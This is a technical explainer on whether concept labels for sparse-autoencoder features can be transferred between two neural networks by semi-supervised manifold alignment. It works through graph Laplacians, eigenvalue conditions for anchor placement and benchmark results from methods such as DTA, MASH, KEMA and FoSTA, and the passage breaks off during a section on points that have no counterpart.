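# Aligning the latent spaces of two neural networks from a few anchors, and when concept labels transfer

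## What would it take to move concept labels from one network to another?

A neural network turns each input, such as an email or a photograph, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, have labeled many of the patterns in these numbers with short descriptions such as "political leaders" or "diseases and conditions". Each label applies only to the network in which the pattern was found, so researchers have to start again when a new network comes out.

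Manifold alignment is a family of methods for matching two datasets that describe the same things in different coordinates. The semi-supervised kind starts from a few pairs of points known to correspond and uses the shape of each dataset to match the rest. It might be able to transfer concept labels between the latent spaces of two networks, but only if both networks arrange the same inputs in a similar way, which is not always true.

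Suppose a company runs an older network A, in which researchers have found and described many patterns, and a newer network B, in which nobody has described any. An engineer has run some emails through both. One pattern in A is described as "online scams and fraudulent emails". The engineer wants to find the pattern in B, if B has one, that fits the same description.

### The parts of the problem

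An activation is the vector that a network produces at one of its layers for one input, and the latent space of that layer is the space in which all such vectors lie. An email might become 2,000 numbers in A and 4,000 in B. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) gives a simpler example, an autoencoder trained on images of handwritten digits. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. This one compresses each image into only two numbers, so each image becomes a point on a plane, and that plane is the latent space.

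Data rarely fill the space that contains them. If you gradually raise the top edge of a shoe in a small photograph, the resulting images trace a curve through the space of all possible images, even though each has hundreds of pixels. Such a curve, or a curved surface with somewhat more dimensions, is called a manifold. Moschella stresses that when two latent spaces resemble each other, they do so only on the manifolds the data occupy, not throughout the surrounding spaces. A map between them that fits ordinary emails is therefore not guaranteed to fit unusual ones.

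A feature is a direction or unit in a latent space that responds to a recognisable property of the input. Single neurons make poor features. As *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) explains, one neuron often fires for unrelated inputs, largely because networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. In the form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give, it takes an activation x of n numbers and computes

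f = σ(Ex + b), then x̂ = Df + c

where E and D are matrices, b and c are shifts, and σ sets small values to zero. The list f is much longer than x, but training penalises non-zero entries while pushing x̂ towards x, so each activation ends up as a sum of a few columns of D. Those columns are the candidate features. McDougall and colleagues call them "latents" instead, to keep what the SAE has learned apart from the concept that people hope it stands for. The scam feature of the running case is modelled on a real one: Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of a public set of SAEs for the Gemma 3 language models, shows a feature that responds to phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" and "defrauding".

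A concept label is a short description of a feature. There are millions of features, too many to label by hand, so a language model is given the texts on which a feature is most active and writes the label. To score the label, a model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that a label made this way is based only on when the feature is active, not on what the feature does to the output.

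Two other tools tie concepts to activations, and both need examples already sorted by concept. A probe is a simple classifier, such as one trained to tell scam emails from ordinary ones by their activations in A. Researchers add a steering vector to activations to push the output towards a concept. One way to compute the vector is to subtract the average activation on ordinary emails from the average on scam emails. Steering through an SAE feature works similarly. Ronge and colleagues recount a case in which Anthropic's researchers raised a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its normal maximum, and the model then advised walking across the bridge to reach a nearby shop, where before it had advised just walking.

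The last piece is the anchor, which is a pair of points from the same input, one in each latent space. Every email the engineer has run through both networks provides an anchor.

### Why the coordinates cannot be compared directly

If the scam feature points along some list of numbers in A, the tempting shortcut is to look along the same list in B. This fails even when B has the same size, the same design and the same training data. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the reasons. Take a network that computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are its weights and σ is the non-linear step between them. Multiply the incoming weights by an invertible matrix g and the outgoing weights by its inverse. If σ(gz) = gσ(z), the two changes cancel:

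W₂g⁻¹σ(gW₁x) = W₂g⁻¹gσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

The output is the same for every input, but the activations in the middle are different. σ determines which matrices work. Reordering the units always works when every unit applies the same function. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, each unit can also be scaled by a positive factor. If there is no non-linear step, any invertible matrix works, including rotations. The same freedom exists between the query and key weights in a transformer's attention layers.

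A network's activations can change without changing its output if the outgoing weights change to match. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and the outgoing weights are (2, 5), so the output is 3×2 + 1×5 = 11. The output is still 11 if we swap the units, giving (1, 3) with weights (5, 2); stretch the first unit tenfold, giving (30, 1) with weights (0.2, 5); or rotate by a right angle, giving (−1, 3) with weights (−5, 2). A label attached to the first number would apply to 3, 1, 30 or −1, depending on the version, and the training data give no reason to prefer one over another.

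In Moschella's example, training the digit autoencoder several times from scratch gave latent spaces that looked rotated or flipped relative to each other, but the distances between points stayed roughly the same. If this were true of networks in general, a few anchors would be enough to find the rotation or flip, and the rest of the problem would be routine.

Two networks that compute the same function need not share a geometry, however. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and showed that changes which preserve the function can also add, duplicate and rescale features. For example, adding a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero leaves the output unchanged, but the new unit's values now count in every distance between activations. For XOR, a simple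 logical function, they presented networks that implement exactly the same function but whose tables of similarities between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. Networks with more spare units can differ more. They also proved that, under certain conditions, choosing the equivalent network with the smallest weights restores a unique geometry. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that networks converge on one geometry as they grow, therefore depends on evidence about what training does in practice.

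### Three claims that are easy to run together

An engineer who says they "found A's scam feature in B" may mean any of three things, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the inputs match, meaning that the map sends A's activation for a given email close to B's activation for the same email. This is easy to test on emails that were not used to fit the map. The test is also easy to pass, because length, language and general topic alone may be enough to pick one email out of a thousand.

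A stronger claim is that moving along A's scam direction corresponds to moving along a particular direction in B. Matching inputs well does not establish this. With 500 anchors and 2,000 dimensions in A, infinitely many linear maps fit every anchor exactly. These maps give the same result for any linear combination of the anchors, but they can differ everywhere else. If hardly any of the 500 emails were scams, the scam direction may lie mostly where the maps differ.

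The claim people care about is that the label is true of B. Ronge and colleagues adopt a two-part standard from the philosopher Freiesleben: a part of a network represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept, and if manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the output. A direction can meet the first condition without meeting the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about probes, which may pick up a correlate of a concept that the model does not use. B's direction might respond to every pushy sales email, fraudulent or not, and still align closely with A's scam feature on the engineer's sample.

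The label may not be quite accurate even for A. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested automatic labels inside one language model, Gemma-3-27B, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content, not wording or language. At layer 53, these features failed to fire on 7.3% of English rewordings and 30.1% of Serbian versions. Serbian text can be converted letter by letter between the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets without changing its meaning, yet the features missed 25.6% of the Latin versions and 34.6% of the Cyrillic ones. Karne treats the gap between languages as an upper bound, because the selection favoured English and Russian, and a more general feature may sometimes have fired in place of the missing one. The comparison between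 alphabets does not have the selection problem. In a sample of the failing features, the labels were largely accurate on the texts a model had used to write them.

This matters for transfer because even a perfect map copies the label with its omissions. If B's training data covered languages that A's did not, B's feature may fail on different inputs, but the label "online scams and fraudulent emails" will look just as convincing for both features.

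### When anchors are scarce

Anchors are easy to collect for two text models, because anyone can run the same passages through both. Whole passages make better pairs than single words, since the models may split text into different tokens. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) used half a million passages. The engineer in the running case has no obvious need for a method designed for a handful of pairs.

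In other cases, there is a real need to work from few anchors. If A processes images and B processes text, no input goes into both, so an anchor has to be something like a photograph with a caption that a person wrote. A firm may have kept the vectors from a retired model but deleted the emails behind them, so it has nothing to put through B. Some pairs require an expert, such as a radiologist who judges whether a scan and a written finding describe the same abnormality.

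A large set of anchors can also contain few or none for a particular concept, and a user of two text models should worry about this case. Karne cites figures for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in which Serbian accounts for roughly 0.2 to 0.27% of pages, with perhaps three in ten Serbian texts in Cyrillic. A million pages drawn evenly would then contain 600 to 800 in Serbian Cyrillic. There could well be no scam emails among them, in which case the engineer would have no anchors for the concept in question.

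### What labelling each network afresh costs

Transferring concept labels would avoid repeating a large job for every model. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to produce its SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 family, whose largest member has 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues describe such suites of tools as costly compared with probes and steering vectors.

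Labels are fairly cheap to write. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports a cost of $0.006 per feature with a small labelling model and under $0.13 with the strongest ones. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) counts 425,984 features in one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small model, with about 16,000 features on each of its 26 layers. Labelling them all would cost between about $2,600 and $55,000. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) estimates that labelling and checking one feature of a closely related kind costs $0.0235. Google DeepMind trained wider SAEs, with about 256,000 features each, at three places in every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. At that rate, labelling the SAEs at just one of those places across all layers would cost about $375,000.

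A large laboratory could afford these sums, and checking labels is getting cheaper. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports $58 per 100,000 features for one kind of check, against an estimated $588 with a general language model. But the expense recurs with each release, and someone has to train the SAEs before anyone can label them. That is a serious obstacle for an outside auditor who faces a new model every few months. Transfer is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs to check whether the transferred labels are right.

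### The 2022 proposal

The 2022 forum post *Translating between Latent Spaces* proposed an early version of this idea for interpretability. It suggested finding simple concepts in simple models, where they are easier to spot, and using them as a starting point for interpreting complex models. The post was written under John Wentworth's mentorship during a research sprint of SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

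The post starts with a toy world of ten cells in a row. A red circle moves one cell to the right at each step and jumps back to the first cell after reaching the last. Two adjacent blue circles move together and bounce off the edges. Two Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities, describe this world. One has three variables, which give the position of the blue circles, the position of the red circle, and the direction blue is moving. The other has a variable for each of the ten cells, with six possible values that cover what the cell contains and, if blue is there, its direction.

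The concept "direction of blue" is the third number in the three-number model. The cell-by-cell model has no fixed place for it, so one must scan the cells for any state that includes a moving blue circle. The post calls a function that reads a concept's value from a latent state a "latent concept identifier". To transfer an identifier from the three-number model to the cell-by-cell model, one can generate many observations, compute the latent state for each in both models, read blue's direction from the three-number state, and train a decision tree or small network to predict that direction from the cell-by-cell state.

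In the limit of complete data this becomes a formula. Let l₁ and l₂ be the functions that turn an observation into a latent state in each model, and let c₁ be the identifier in the first. Then the identifier in the second is

c₂(z) = c₁(l₁(l₂⁻¹(z)))

To label a latent state z of the second model, one can recover the observation that produced it, run that observation through the first model, and read the concept there. Recovering the observation requires l₂ to be invertible, so that no two observations share a latent state. This means that the second model loses no information, but real networks routinely discard some. *Translating between Latent Spaces* acknowledges in a footnote that invertibility is a strong assumption.

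In a modest experiment with actual networks, the team trained a smaller and a larger variational autoencoder (an autoencoder that also learns to generate new examples) on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The smaller one typically used five dimensions of its latent space and the larger one ten. To find a vector for "shoe height", the team added two white pixels to the top of a whitened shoe picture and recorded the change in activation. In the smaller network, moving along that vector made shoes taller, at least nearby. In the larger one, it made them both taller and brighter, and attempts to find separate directions for height and brightness failed.

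The team looked for the direction separately in each network, using the same pair of pictures and no map between the networks. They found a direction in both, but even with identical inputs, "shoe height" was a fair label only in the smaller network, and the proposal depended on the label holding in the larger one.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that when two models make the same predictions, certain conditions guarantee that one model's internal variables can be expressed faithfully in terms of the other's. They also prove that no more general conditions guarantee this, so agreement on predictions alone is not enough.

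For an email that has gone through both networks, the engineer can apply the post's formula without inverting anything. The email is on file, so the engineer can look up the value of A's scam feature and record it next to B's activation. This fixes c₂ at the anchors but leaves its value open at every other point of B's latent space. In the ten-cell world, a decision tree can fill in the missing values because the true rule is short. With thousands of dimensions and few anchors, far too many rules fit the anchors. The obvious place to look for help is the unpaired data, whose shape may show which points belong together.

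## How does semi-supervised manifold alignment work?

Suppose the engineer has A's vectors for 1,000 old emails but the text of only 50. The engineer runs those 50 through B, along with 950 recent emails, and gets 1,000 vectors from B. The 50 shared emails are the anchors, and the other 1,900 vectors are unpaired. Semi-supervised manifold alignment puts all 2,000 vectors into one graph, linking near neighbours within each network and the two vectors of each anchor. It then gives every vector new coordinates that keep linked vectors close together. If this works, B's vector for a recent email lands near A's vectors for similar old emails, including ones that B never processed.

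*Manifold Alignment* (Wang, Krafft and Mahadevan, 2011) gives the standard form of the method. The main assumption is that both datasets lie on the same low-dimensional manifold. The method also needs a measure of similarity between points in the same dataset, but not between points in different datasets. This suits latent spaces, because the coordinates of A's space and B's space mean different things.

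### From two datasets to one graph

Start with A alone. For each vector, find its nearest neighbours, say ten of them, and draw an edge to each. A common choice gives the edge between x and y the weight exp(−‖x − y‖²/t), where t sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Very close pairs get a weight near 1 and distant pairs a weight near 0. Collect the weights in a matrix W_A, and build W_B from B's vectors in the same way. A third matrix, C, records the anchors: its entry is 1 where a vector from A and a vector from B come from the same email, and 0 everywhere else. The joint weight matrix is

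W = [ νW_A, μC ; μC′, νW_B ]

where the semicolon starts a new row of blocks and C′ is C with its rows and columns swapped. The number ν says how much local similarity counts, and μ says how much the anchors count. Wang and colleagues typically set both to 1. If μ is tiny, the two datasets barely influence each other. If ν is tiny, the anchors meet but the unpaired points can go almost anywhere.

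Let F be a table with one row of new coordinates for each of the 2,000 vectors. The loss for F is the sum, over all linked pairs, of the edge weight times the squared distance between the two rows, so placing a pair far apart adds more to the loss when its edge is heavier.

This cost can be written compactly with the graph Laplacian L = D − W, where D is the diagonal matrix of W's row sums. For a single coordinate f, an edge of weight w between points i and j adds wfᵢ² + wfⱼ² − 2wfᵢfⱼ to the product f′Lf, which equals w(fᵢ − fⱼ)². Summing over the edges, and then over the columns of F, gives the total cost tr(F′LF), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

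Putting every point at zero would make the loss zero, so the minimisation needs a constraint. The simplest is F′F = I, which gives each coordinate vector length one and makes different coordinates perpendicular. Calculus then gives Lf = λf for the best coordinates, so they are eigenvectors of L. Multiplying by f′ gives f′Lf = λ, so each coordinate's eigenvalue is its loss. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is constant and has zero loss, but it puts all points in the same place, so the method discards it and keeps the next few. Wang and colleagues use F′DF = I instead, which gives well-connected points more weight. The worked example below uses F′F = I because the arithmetic is easier.

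An anchor in this scheme is a soft constraint, so its two vectors may end up apart if their neighbours pull hard enough. This is useful when some pairs are doubtful. A hard constraint merges the two vectors into one point that keeps the edges of both. Making μ very large has almost the same effect, except that an anchored pair still counts twice in F′F, where a merged point counts once.

### Two chains of three points

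Suppose each network has three vectors linked in a row, a1–a2–a3 and b1–b2–b3, and every edge has weight 1. Very strong ties connect a1 to b1 and a3 to b3. The method has to match a2 with b2 without a direct tie between them.

The coordinate (1, 0, −1) on both chains gives each of the four edges a length of 1, so its loss is 4. Its squared length is also 4, so rescaling it to length one reduces the loss to 1. No other non-constant coordinate has a lower loss. A one-dimensional embedding therefore matches all three pairs, including the one without an anchor.

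The next coordinate is zero at the ends, 1 at a2 and −1 at b2. Its loss is again 4, but its squared length is only 2, so its eigenvalue is 2. This coordinate separates the middle points. In a two-dimensional embedding, a2 lies 1.41 from b2 and only 0.87 from b1 and b3, so adding the second dimension makes the alignment worse by giving a2 the wrong nearest neighbour.

Merging the anchors makes the outcome less certain. The two chains become a ring of four points with eigenvalues 0, 2, 2 and 4. The coordinate that matches the middle points and the one that separates them now both have eigenvalue 2, so a computer may return any mixture of the two.

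Without the tie between a3 and b3, the smoothest coordinate becomes (0, 1, 1.62) on the first chain and (0, −1, −1.62) on the second, with an eigenvalue of about 0.38. The joint graph is now a single line from a3 through the anchor to b3, and the smoothest coordinate on a line runs from one end to the other. So a3 and b3, which correspond, sit at opposite extremes, and the point of the second chain closest to a3 is b1. Adding the next coordinate, (1, 0, −1) with eigenvalue 1, does not fix the match, because a3 is then closest to b2.

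### The rule for identical graphs

The same pattern holds for any two identical graphs. Let G be the Laplacian of one copy, and let P be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each anchored point and 0 for the rest. With ν = 1, the joint Laplacian is

L = [ G + μP, −μP ; −μP, G + μP ]

Swapping the two copies leaves L unchanged. We can therefore choose every eigenvector to have one of two forms: equal on both copies, (g, g), or of opposite sign, (g, −g). Substituting each form into Lf = λf gives

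- for (g, g): Gg = λg
- for (g, −g): (G + 2μP)g = λg

The ties cancel out in the equal solutions, so these are the coordinates that one graph would have alone. They put every point exactly on its counterpart. The opposite solutions separate every pair for which g is not zero. When μ is very large, a non-zero value at an anchor adds a large penalty, so g shrinks to zero there. The remaining eigenvalues approach those of G_U, which is G with the rows and columns of the anchored points deleted.

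The method ranks all these coordinates by eigenvalue and keeps the lowest k. A k-dimensional embedding therefore matches every pair when

λₖ(G) < λ_min(G_U)

where λₖ(G) is the k-th non-constant eigenvalue of the graph and λ_min(G_U) is the smallest eigenvalue of the restricted matrix. For the three-point chain, G has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. With both ends anchored, G_U is the single number 2, so one dimension works and two do not. With one end anchored, the smallest eigenvalue of G_U is 0.38, which is already below 1.

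Under this rule, matching every pair in k dimensions takes at least k + 1 anchors, because a standard theorem on eigenvalues of submatrices implies that λ_min(G_U) is at most λₛ(G) when there are s anchors.

The margin can also be very small. For a chain of 100 points with both ends anchored, λ₁(G) is about 0.00099 and λ_min(G_U) is about 0.00101, a difference of 2%. Graphs built from two real networks are never identical, and even a small mismatch would mix the matching coordinate with the separating one.

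Anchor placement matters most for the engineer. Suppose m emails form a cluster with no anchor in it, and the edges leaving the cluster have total weight w in each network's graph. A coordinate that is 1 on A's copy of the cluster, −1 on B's copy and 0 elsewhere has a Rayleigh quotient of w/m, so λ_min(G_U) is at most w/m, however many anchors lie outside the cluster. For 50 scam emails joined to the rest by five edges of weight 1, the bound is 0.1. The more sharply both networks separate scams from other emails, the smaller the penalty for sending the two scam clusters in opposite directions.

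### Early experiments

The first work on this idea used hard constraints. In *Learning High Dimensional Correspondences from Low Dimensional Manifolds* (2003), Ham, Lee and Saul used 200 greyscale images each of a teapot and an action figure, seen from many angles. For 120 of them, they told the algorithm which images showed the same angle. Given a picture of one object, the algorithm had to reconstruct the other from the same angle.

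A linear network and a small neural network trained on the 120 pairs overfitted badly, because they had far more parameters than examples. Two linear methods, principal components analysis and factor analysis, did better. They treat the partner of each unpaired image as missing data and fill it in while fitting a 15-dimensional subspace to both sets of images. A version of locally linear embedding with only three dimensions had the lowest error. Locally linear embedding writes each point as a weighted average of its neighbours, then finds a few coordinates in which the same weights still approximately reconstruct each point. Ham and colleagues forced each anchor to have the same coordinates in both datasets.

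Another experiment used the words of a set of encyclopedia articles, split into lists of 968 and 969 with 90 words in both. Each word was described by how often it occurred in each article. Related words from the two lists ended up close together, such as "poets" from one and "verse" from the other, but this result is shown only through a picture of examples, without an error rate. The two lists also used the same articles, so their neighbour graphs were probably more alike than those of two separately trained networks would be. The viewpoint experiment paired 60% of the images, so it provides little evidence about how well the method works with only a few anchors.

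In *Semisupervised Alignment of Manifolds* (2005), Ham, Lee and Saul switched to graph Laplacians and described two algorithms. One takes known coordinates for some points, such as the camera angle of a picture, and makes both datasets agree with them. The other takes pairs of points and penalizes pairs whose members end up apart, which is the soft tie described above. They tested the approach on images that varied in pose and viewing angle.

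Wang and colleagues later tried this method on two models of the same protein, a chain of 215 amino acids, after enlarging one model fourfold. They used a quarter of the amino acids as anchors. The anchors aligned, but the other points were "not aligned well", a poor result for a method meant to place unanchored points. The eigenvalue rule does not predict this failure, since anchors were plentiful along the chain. The enlargement may have caused it. If edge weights fall off exponentially with raw distance, a weight of 0.1 in the original becomes 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 in the enlarged copy, and the two graphs are no longer comparable. The same problem could arise when aligning latent spaces, because activations in one network are often much larger than in another. Choosing the distance scale t separately for each network would help.

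### Linear maps and rotations

The joint Laplacian gives coordinates only to points in the graph, so when another email arrives, the engineer has to interpolate or solve the problem again. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a linear version, which learns one matrix per dataset, F_A and F_B, and places a vector x from A at xF_A. The loss becomes tr(F′X′LXF), where X holds both datasets in separate blocks. The product F_A F_B⁺, where F_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of F_B, maps vectors from A's space into B's. Because this map is linear, it can also map directions, such as A's scam direction, which the basic method cannot do. But a linear map cannot straighten a manifold that is curved differently in the two spaces.

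Their largest test used speeches from the European Parliament in English and Italian. They described each speech by its counts of the 4,000 most common words in its language, trained on 10,000 translated pairs, and searched for the right translation of each of 49,708 other speeches. The correct Italian speech ranked first 86% of the time, compared with 52% for an ordinary least-squares map. The gain came from the neighbour graph and the reduction to 200 dimensions, which limited overfitting. Unpaired data did not contribute, because every training speech had a partner. A Procrustes map, which in its basic form is only a rotation or reflection, came within about 6 percentage points of the best result after a separate reduction to 200 dimensions.

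Another of their experiments is closer to transferring concept labels. They fitted two topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of word lists, to the same 1,740 machine learning and neuroscience papers, with 400 topics each. Before alignment, the first few topics of the two models had little in common. After an alignment that used 20% of the papers as anchors and worked at several levels of detail, corresponding topics shared many words. For example, "road car vehicle autonomous" in one model matched "road autonomous vehicle range" in the other. But the aligned topics were new combinations of the original ones, so a label written for an original topic would not necessarily fit any of them, even though the papers matched.

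Procrustes alignment of manifolds, which Wang and Mahadevan proposed in 2008, embeds each dataset separately, then uses the anchors to rotate and, if necessary, rescale one embedding to match the other. In the three-point example, each chain alone gets the coordinates (1, 0, −1) or their mirror image. A single anchor at one end determines the orientation, so all three pairs match, whereas the joint graph with the same anchor put the chains on opposite sides. The method also aligned the two models of the protein well. It cannot separate the datasets as the joint graph did, because a rotation preserves each embedding's shape. But if the two embeddings have different shapes, even the anchor pairs may not line up.

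### Random walks and shortest paths

The joint matrix W links a vector from A to its partner in B but not to the partner's neighbours. Several newer methods extend each anchor's influence before matching.

*Diffusion Transport Alignment* (Duque, Wolf and Moon, 2022) introduced a method of the same name, DTA, which uses random walks. DTA turns the edge weights in each dataset into probabilities, so that a walker tends to step to a close neighbour. It then calculates how likely a ten-step walk from each point is to reach each anchor, and continues the walk from the anchor's partner in the other dataset. Points whose walks lead to similar places count as close. Finally, DTA pairs the points using optimal transport, which looks for the matching with the smallest total distance across all points.

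Duque and colleagues compared DTA with the 2005 joint-Laplacian method, Procrustes alignment, and MAGAN, a pair of neural networks trained to translate between two datasets. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on one dataset and tested it on points mapped from the other. Some datasets combined two measurements of the same cells, pairing gene activity (RNA) with either protein levels or ATAC, which shows which stretches of DNA are open. Another dataset paired ordinary handwritten digits with rotated, shrunken and blurred copies. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

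| Data | Anchors | Joint Laplacian | Procrustes | MAGAN | DTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein to RNA | 1% | 63.3 | 53.9 | 47.3 | 67.2 |
| Protein to RNA | 10% | 72.2 | 64.2 | 59.0 | 72.5 |
| RNA to ATAC | 1% | 64.2 | 57.4 | 28.6 | 65.8 |
| RNA to ATAC | 10% | 80.7 | 68.3 | 51.9 | 72.2 |
| Digits | 1% | 49.3 | 67.9 | 96.0 | 83.8 |
| Digits | 10% | 82.0 | 84.1 | 98.7 | 91.0 |

DTA is the most consistent, but no method is best in every test. The 2005 method is clearly the best on RNA and ATAC with 10% anchors, and MAGAN is the best on digits but the worst on cells.

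A second experiment is more relevant to an engineer who wants a map between two spaces. Duque and colleagues used each method to guess partners for the unpaired points, then trained a regression on the guessed pairs. With 1% of the data as anchors, a neural network predicting protein levels from RNA had a test error of 0.715 when trained on the anchors alone and 0.130 when trained on DTA's guessed pairs. Training on all the true pairs gave an error of 0.109, so using the unpaired data removed most of the extra error caused by having few anchors.

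For the mapping from RNA to ATAC, DTA's guessed pairs often increased the error. With kernel ridge regression, a smoother kind of model, the error at 1% anchors rose from 0.397 with the anchors alone to 0.419 with DTA's pairs. At 10% anchors, it rose from 0.354 to 0.410. A neural network's error fell with the guessed pairs at 1% anchors but rose slightly at 10%. These results are a reason to compare any alignment with a plain regression on the anchors before trusting it. Duque and colleagues also warn that DTA can mismatch points when one dataset is denser than the other near an anchor.

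Rhodes and Rustad (2024) proposed two related methods in *Graph Integration for Diffusion-Based Manifold Alignment*. One of them, SPUD, measures the shortest path between two points through the joint graph, by way of an anchor. Matching points by this distance fails on the chains with one end anchored, because a3 is two steps from b1 but four from b3. SPUD also has an option that compares how far each point is from the anchor. This matches a3 with b3, since both are two steps from the anchor. On a surface, a ring of points can be equally far from one anchor, so this option needs more anchors.

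The other method, MASH, uses a random walk that can cross between the datasets at the anchors. Averaging over many paths makes it less sensitive to noise than relying on a single shortest path would. MASH can also add likely new pairs and repeat the process, keeping the pairs only if they improve the match on held-out anchors.

Rhodes and Rustad tested both methods on 29 public datasets, with between 5% and 50% of the points as anchors. They created two datasets from each one by dividing its features or by distorting it. SPUD did best when the two halves had different features, a version of MASH without the added pairs did best on rotated data, and DTA did best under added noise. These rankings used the best settings found for each method on each dataset, so they overstate how well all the methods would work for a user with few anchors, who has little data for tuning.

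In one example, the first dataset had four features for 69 breast cancer patients, and the second had five other features for 699 patients, including the same 69. A classifier trained on the first dataset's aligned points predicted the diagnoses in the second with 97% accuracy, against a baseline of 93%. In another example, 5% of the points were anchors, but very few of them were in one of the three classes of seeds, and the two copies of that class were separated in the aligned picture. This resembles what the eigenvalue rule predicts for a cluster without anchors, although MASH does not use the lowest eigenvectors of the joint Laplacian.

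### Class labels in place of pairs

Tags for the same classes can connect the two datasets even if no pairs exist. For example, the firm that deleted its old emails might have kept a note of which vectors came from scams, and someone could tag some of B's emails in the same way.

Tuia and Camps-Valls (2015), in *Kernel Manifold Alignment*, built KEMA for this situation. It extends a linear method that Wang and Mahadevan published in 2011, and it solves

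K(L + μLₛ)KΛ = λKL_dKΛ

Here L is the Laplacian of the neighbour graphs, which have no links between datasets. Lₛ comes from a graph that links all points of the same class across all datasets, and L_d from a graph that links points of different classes. A small λ means that, after projection, neighbours and points of the same class are close together while different classes are far apart. The matrix K contains similarities computed by a kernel function, which allows the projection to be nonlinear, and Λ contains the solutions. On artificial spirals, the linear version could undo a rotation or a change of scale, but only the kernel version could unroll a spiral.

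In a test on photographs from four sources with ten shared classes, KEMA used up to 20 labelled examples per class from one source and three per class from the target source. Its average accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 22.3% without alignment and 51.0% for the best competing method. A classifier trained only on eight labelled examples per class from the target source reached 44.4%, so alignment adds little if labelling a few more examples in B is easy.

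*Manifold Alignment with Label Information* (Duque, Lizotte and colleagues, 2022) describes MALI, a method that combines class labels with random walks. MALI adds up walks of every length to measure how strongly each point is connected to each class. This gives every point a short profile, such as "close to scams, fairly close to adverts, far from invoices". Profiles have the same format in both datasets, so MALI can compare them directly and match points by optimal transport.

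Duque, Lizotte and their co-workers scored individual matches by the share of points that lie closer than the true counterpart, so zero is perfect and random placement gives about one half. On digits and distorted digits with all labels available, MALI scored 0.005 and KEMA 0.027. On RNA and ATAC data, MALI predicted cell types more accurately (75.5% against 53.0%), but KEMA placed individual cells nearer their partners (0.188 against 0.258). They suggest this is because classes that are close in one of these datasets may be far apart in the other, so the two do not fully share a structure. This may also be why DTA's guessed pairs hurt the regression on the same kind of data.

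Rhodes and Rustad (2024), in *Random Forest-Supervised Manifold Alignment*, found a similar difference between aligning classes and matching individual points. On 16 datasets with 30% anchors, classifiers did no better on the coordinates from most alignment methods than on one of the original datasets alone. KEMA was among the exceptions, but it was weak at matching individual points. To address this, they built the neighbour graphs from random forests, collections of decision trees trained to predict the class, so that features irrelevant to the class no longer affect which points count as neighbours.

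Aumon, Lizotte and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *Forest-Guided Semantic Transport for Label-Supervised Manifold Alignment* with FoSTA, which uses random forests and class labels but no anchors. Some of their tests used neural network activations. In one, they used features from DINOv2, a vision network, to represent colour and depth images of the same objects, then hid some of the labels and tried to recover them across the two kinds of image. With 51 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, FoSTA got 32.4% right, linear KEMA 28.7%, kernel KEMA 19.1% and MALI 9.7%. In a test between photographs and human sketches with 125 classes, kernel KEMA did best with 20.9%, followed by FoSTA with 13.7% and MALI with 10.6%. These figures are well above chance, but far too low to justify copying labels without checking them.

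FoSTA scored 0.079 on matching individual colour and depth images. With a similar score on 1,000 emails, about 79 would be closer to a given email than its true counterpart. This could be good enough to find the right broad topic, but "online scams and fraudulent emails" would still be hard to tell from aggressive advertising if the tags put both under "unwanted mail".

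## What if part of one latent space has no counterpart in the other?

Some vectors may have no counterpart at all, unlike the missing pairs discussed so far, which exist but haven't been recorded. Suppose a spam filter now removes scams before they reach B, and none of the 50 shared emails is a scam. A's old vectors then include a group of scam emails that corresponds to nothing among B's vectors.

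An alignment can be partial because the engineer knows only some of the pairs, or because some points have no counterpart. A partial match deliberately leaves some points unpaired. The engineer may need a partial match even after running the same emails through both networks. Each email then has a representation in both, but a feature in one network may have no counterpart in the other, since separately trained networks have some features of their own.

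*Alignments of Manifold Sections of Different Dimensions in Manifold Learning* (Ye and Zhi, 2010) used 20 known pairs to align 100 pictures of one face, turned from left to right at a fixed tilt, with 2,700 pictures of another face that also varied in tilt. In the joint embedding, the 100 pictures correctly formed a curve across the sheet formed by the 2,700. Each of the 100 has a partner among the 2,700, so looking one up makes sense. But a picture of the second face tilted by ten degrees has no partner among the 100, and a nearest-neighbour search would still return one of them. A label such as "facing left" could transfer correctly through that lookup, but a label about tilt could not.

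### Where the joint graph puts a point without a counterpart

The joint Laplacian copes well with unknown pairs, but it gives every point a position. Writing out one row of Lf = λf shows where a point lands:

fᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼfⱼ / (dᵢ − λ)

where dᵢ is the total weight of the edges at point i. With ten edges of weight 1 and an eigenvalue of 0.1, the point's coordinate is the sum of its neighbours' coordinates divided by 9.9, which is almost their average. A vector from A without a counterpart therefore lands among its neighbours from A. If the alignment has worked for those neighbours, their partners from B are there too, and one of them becomes its match.

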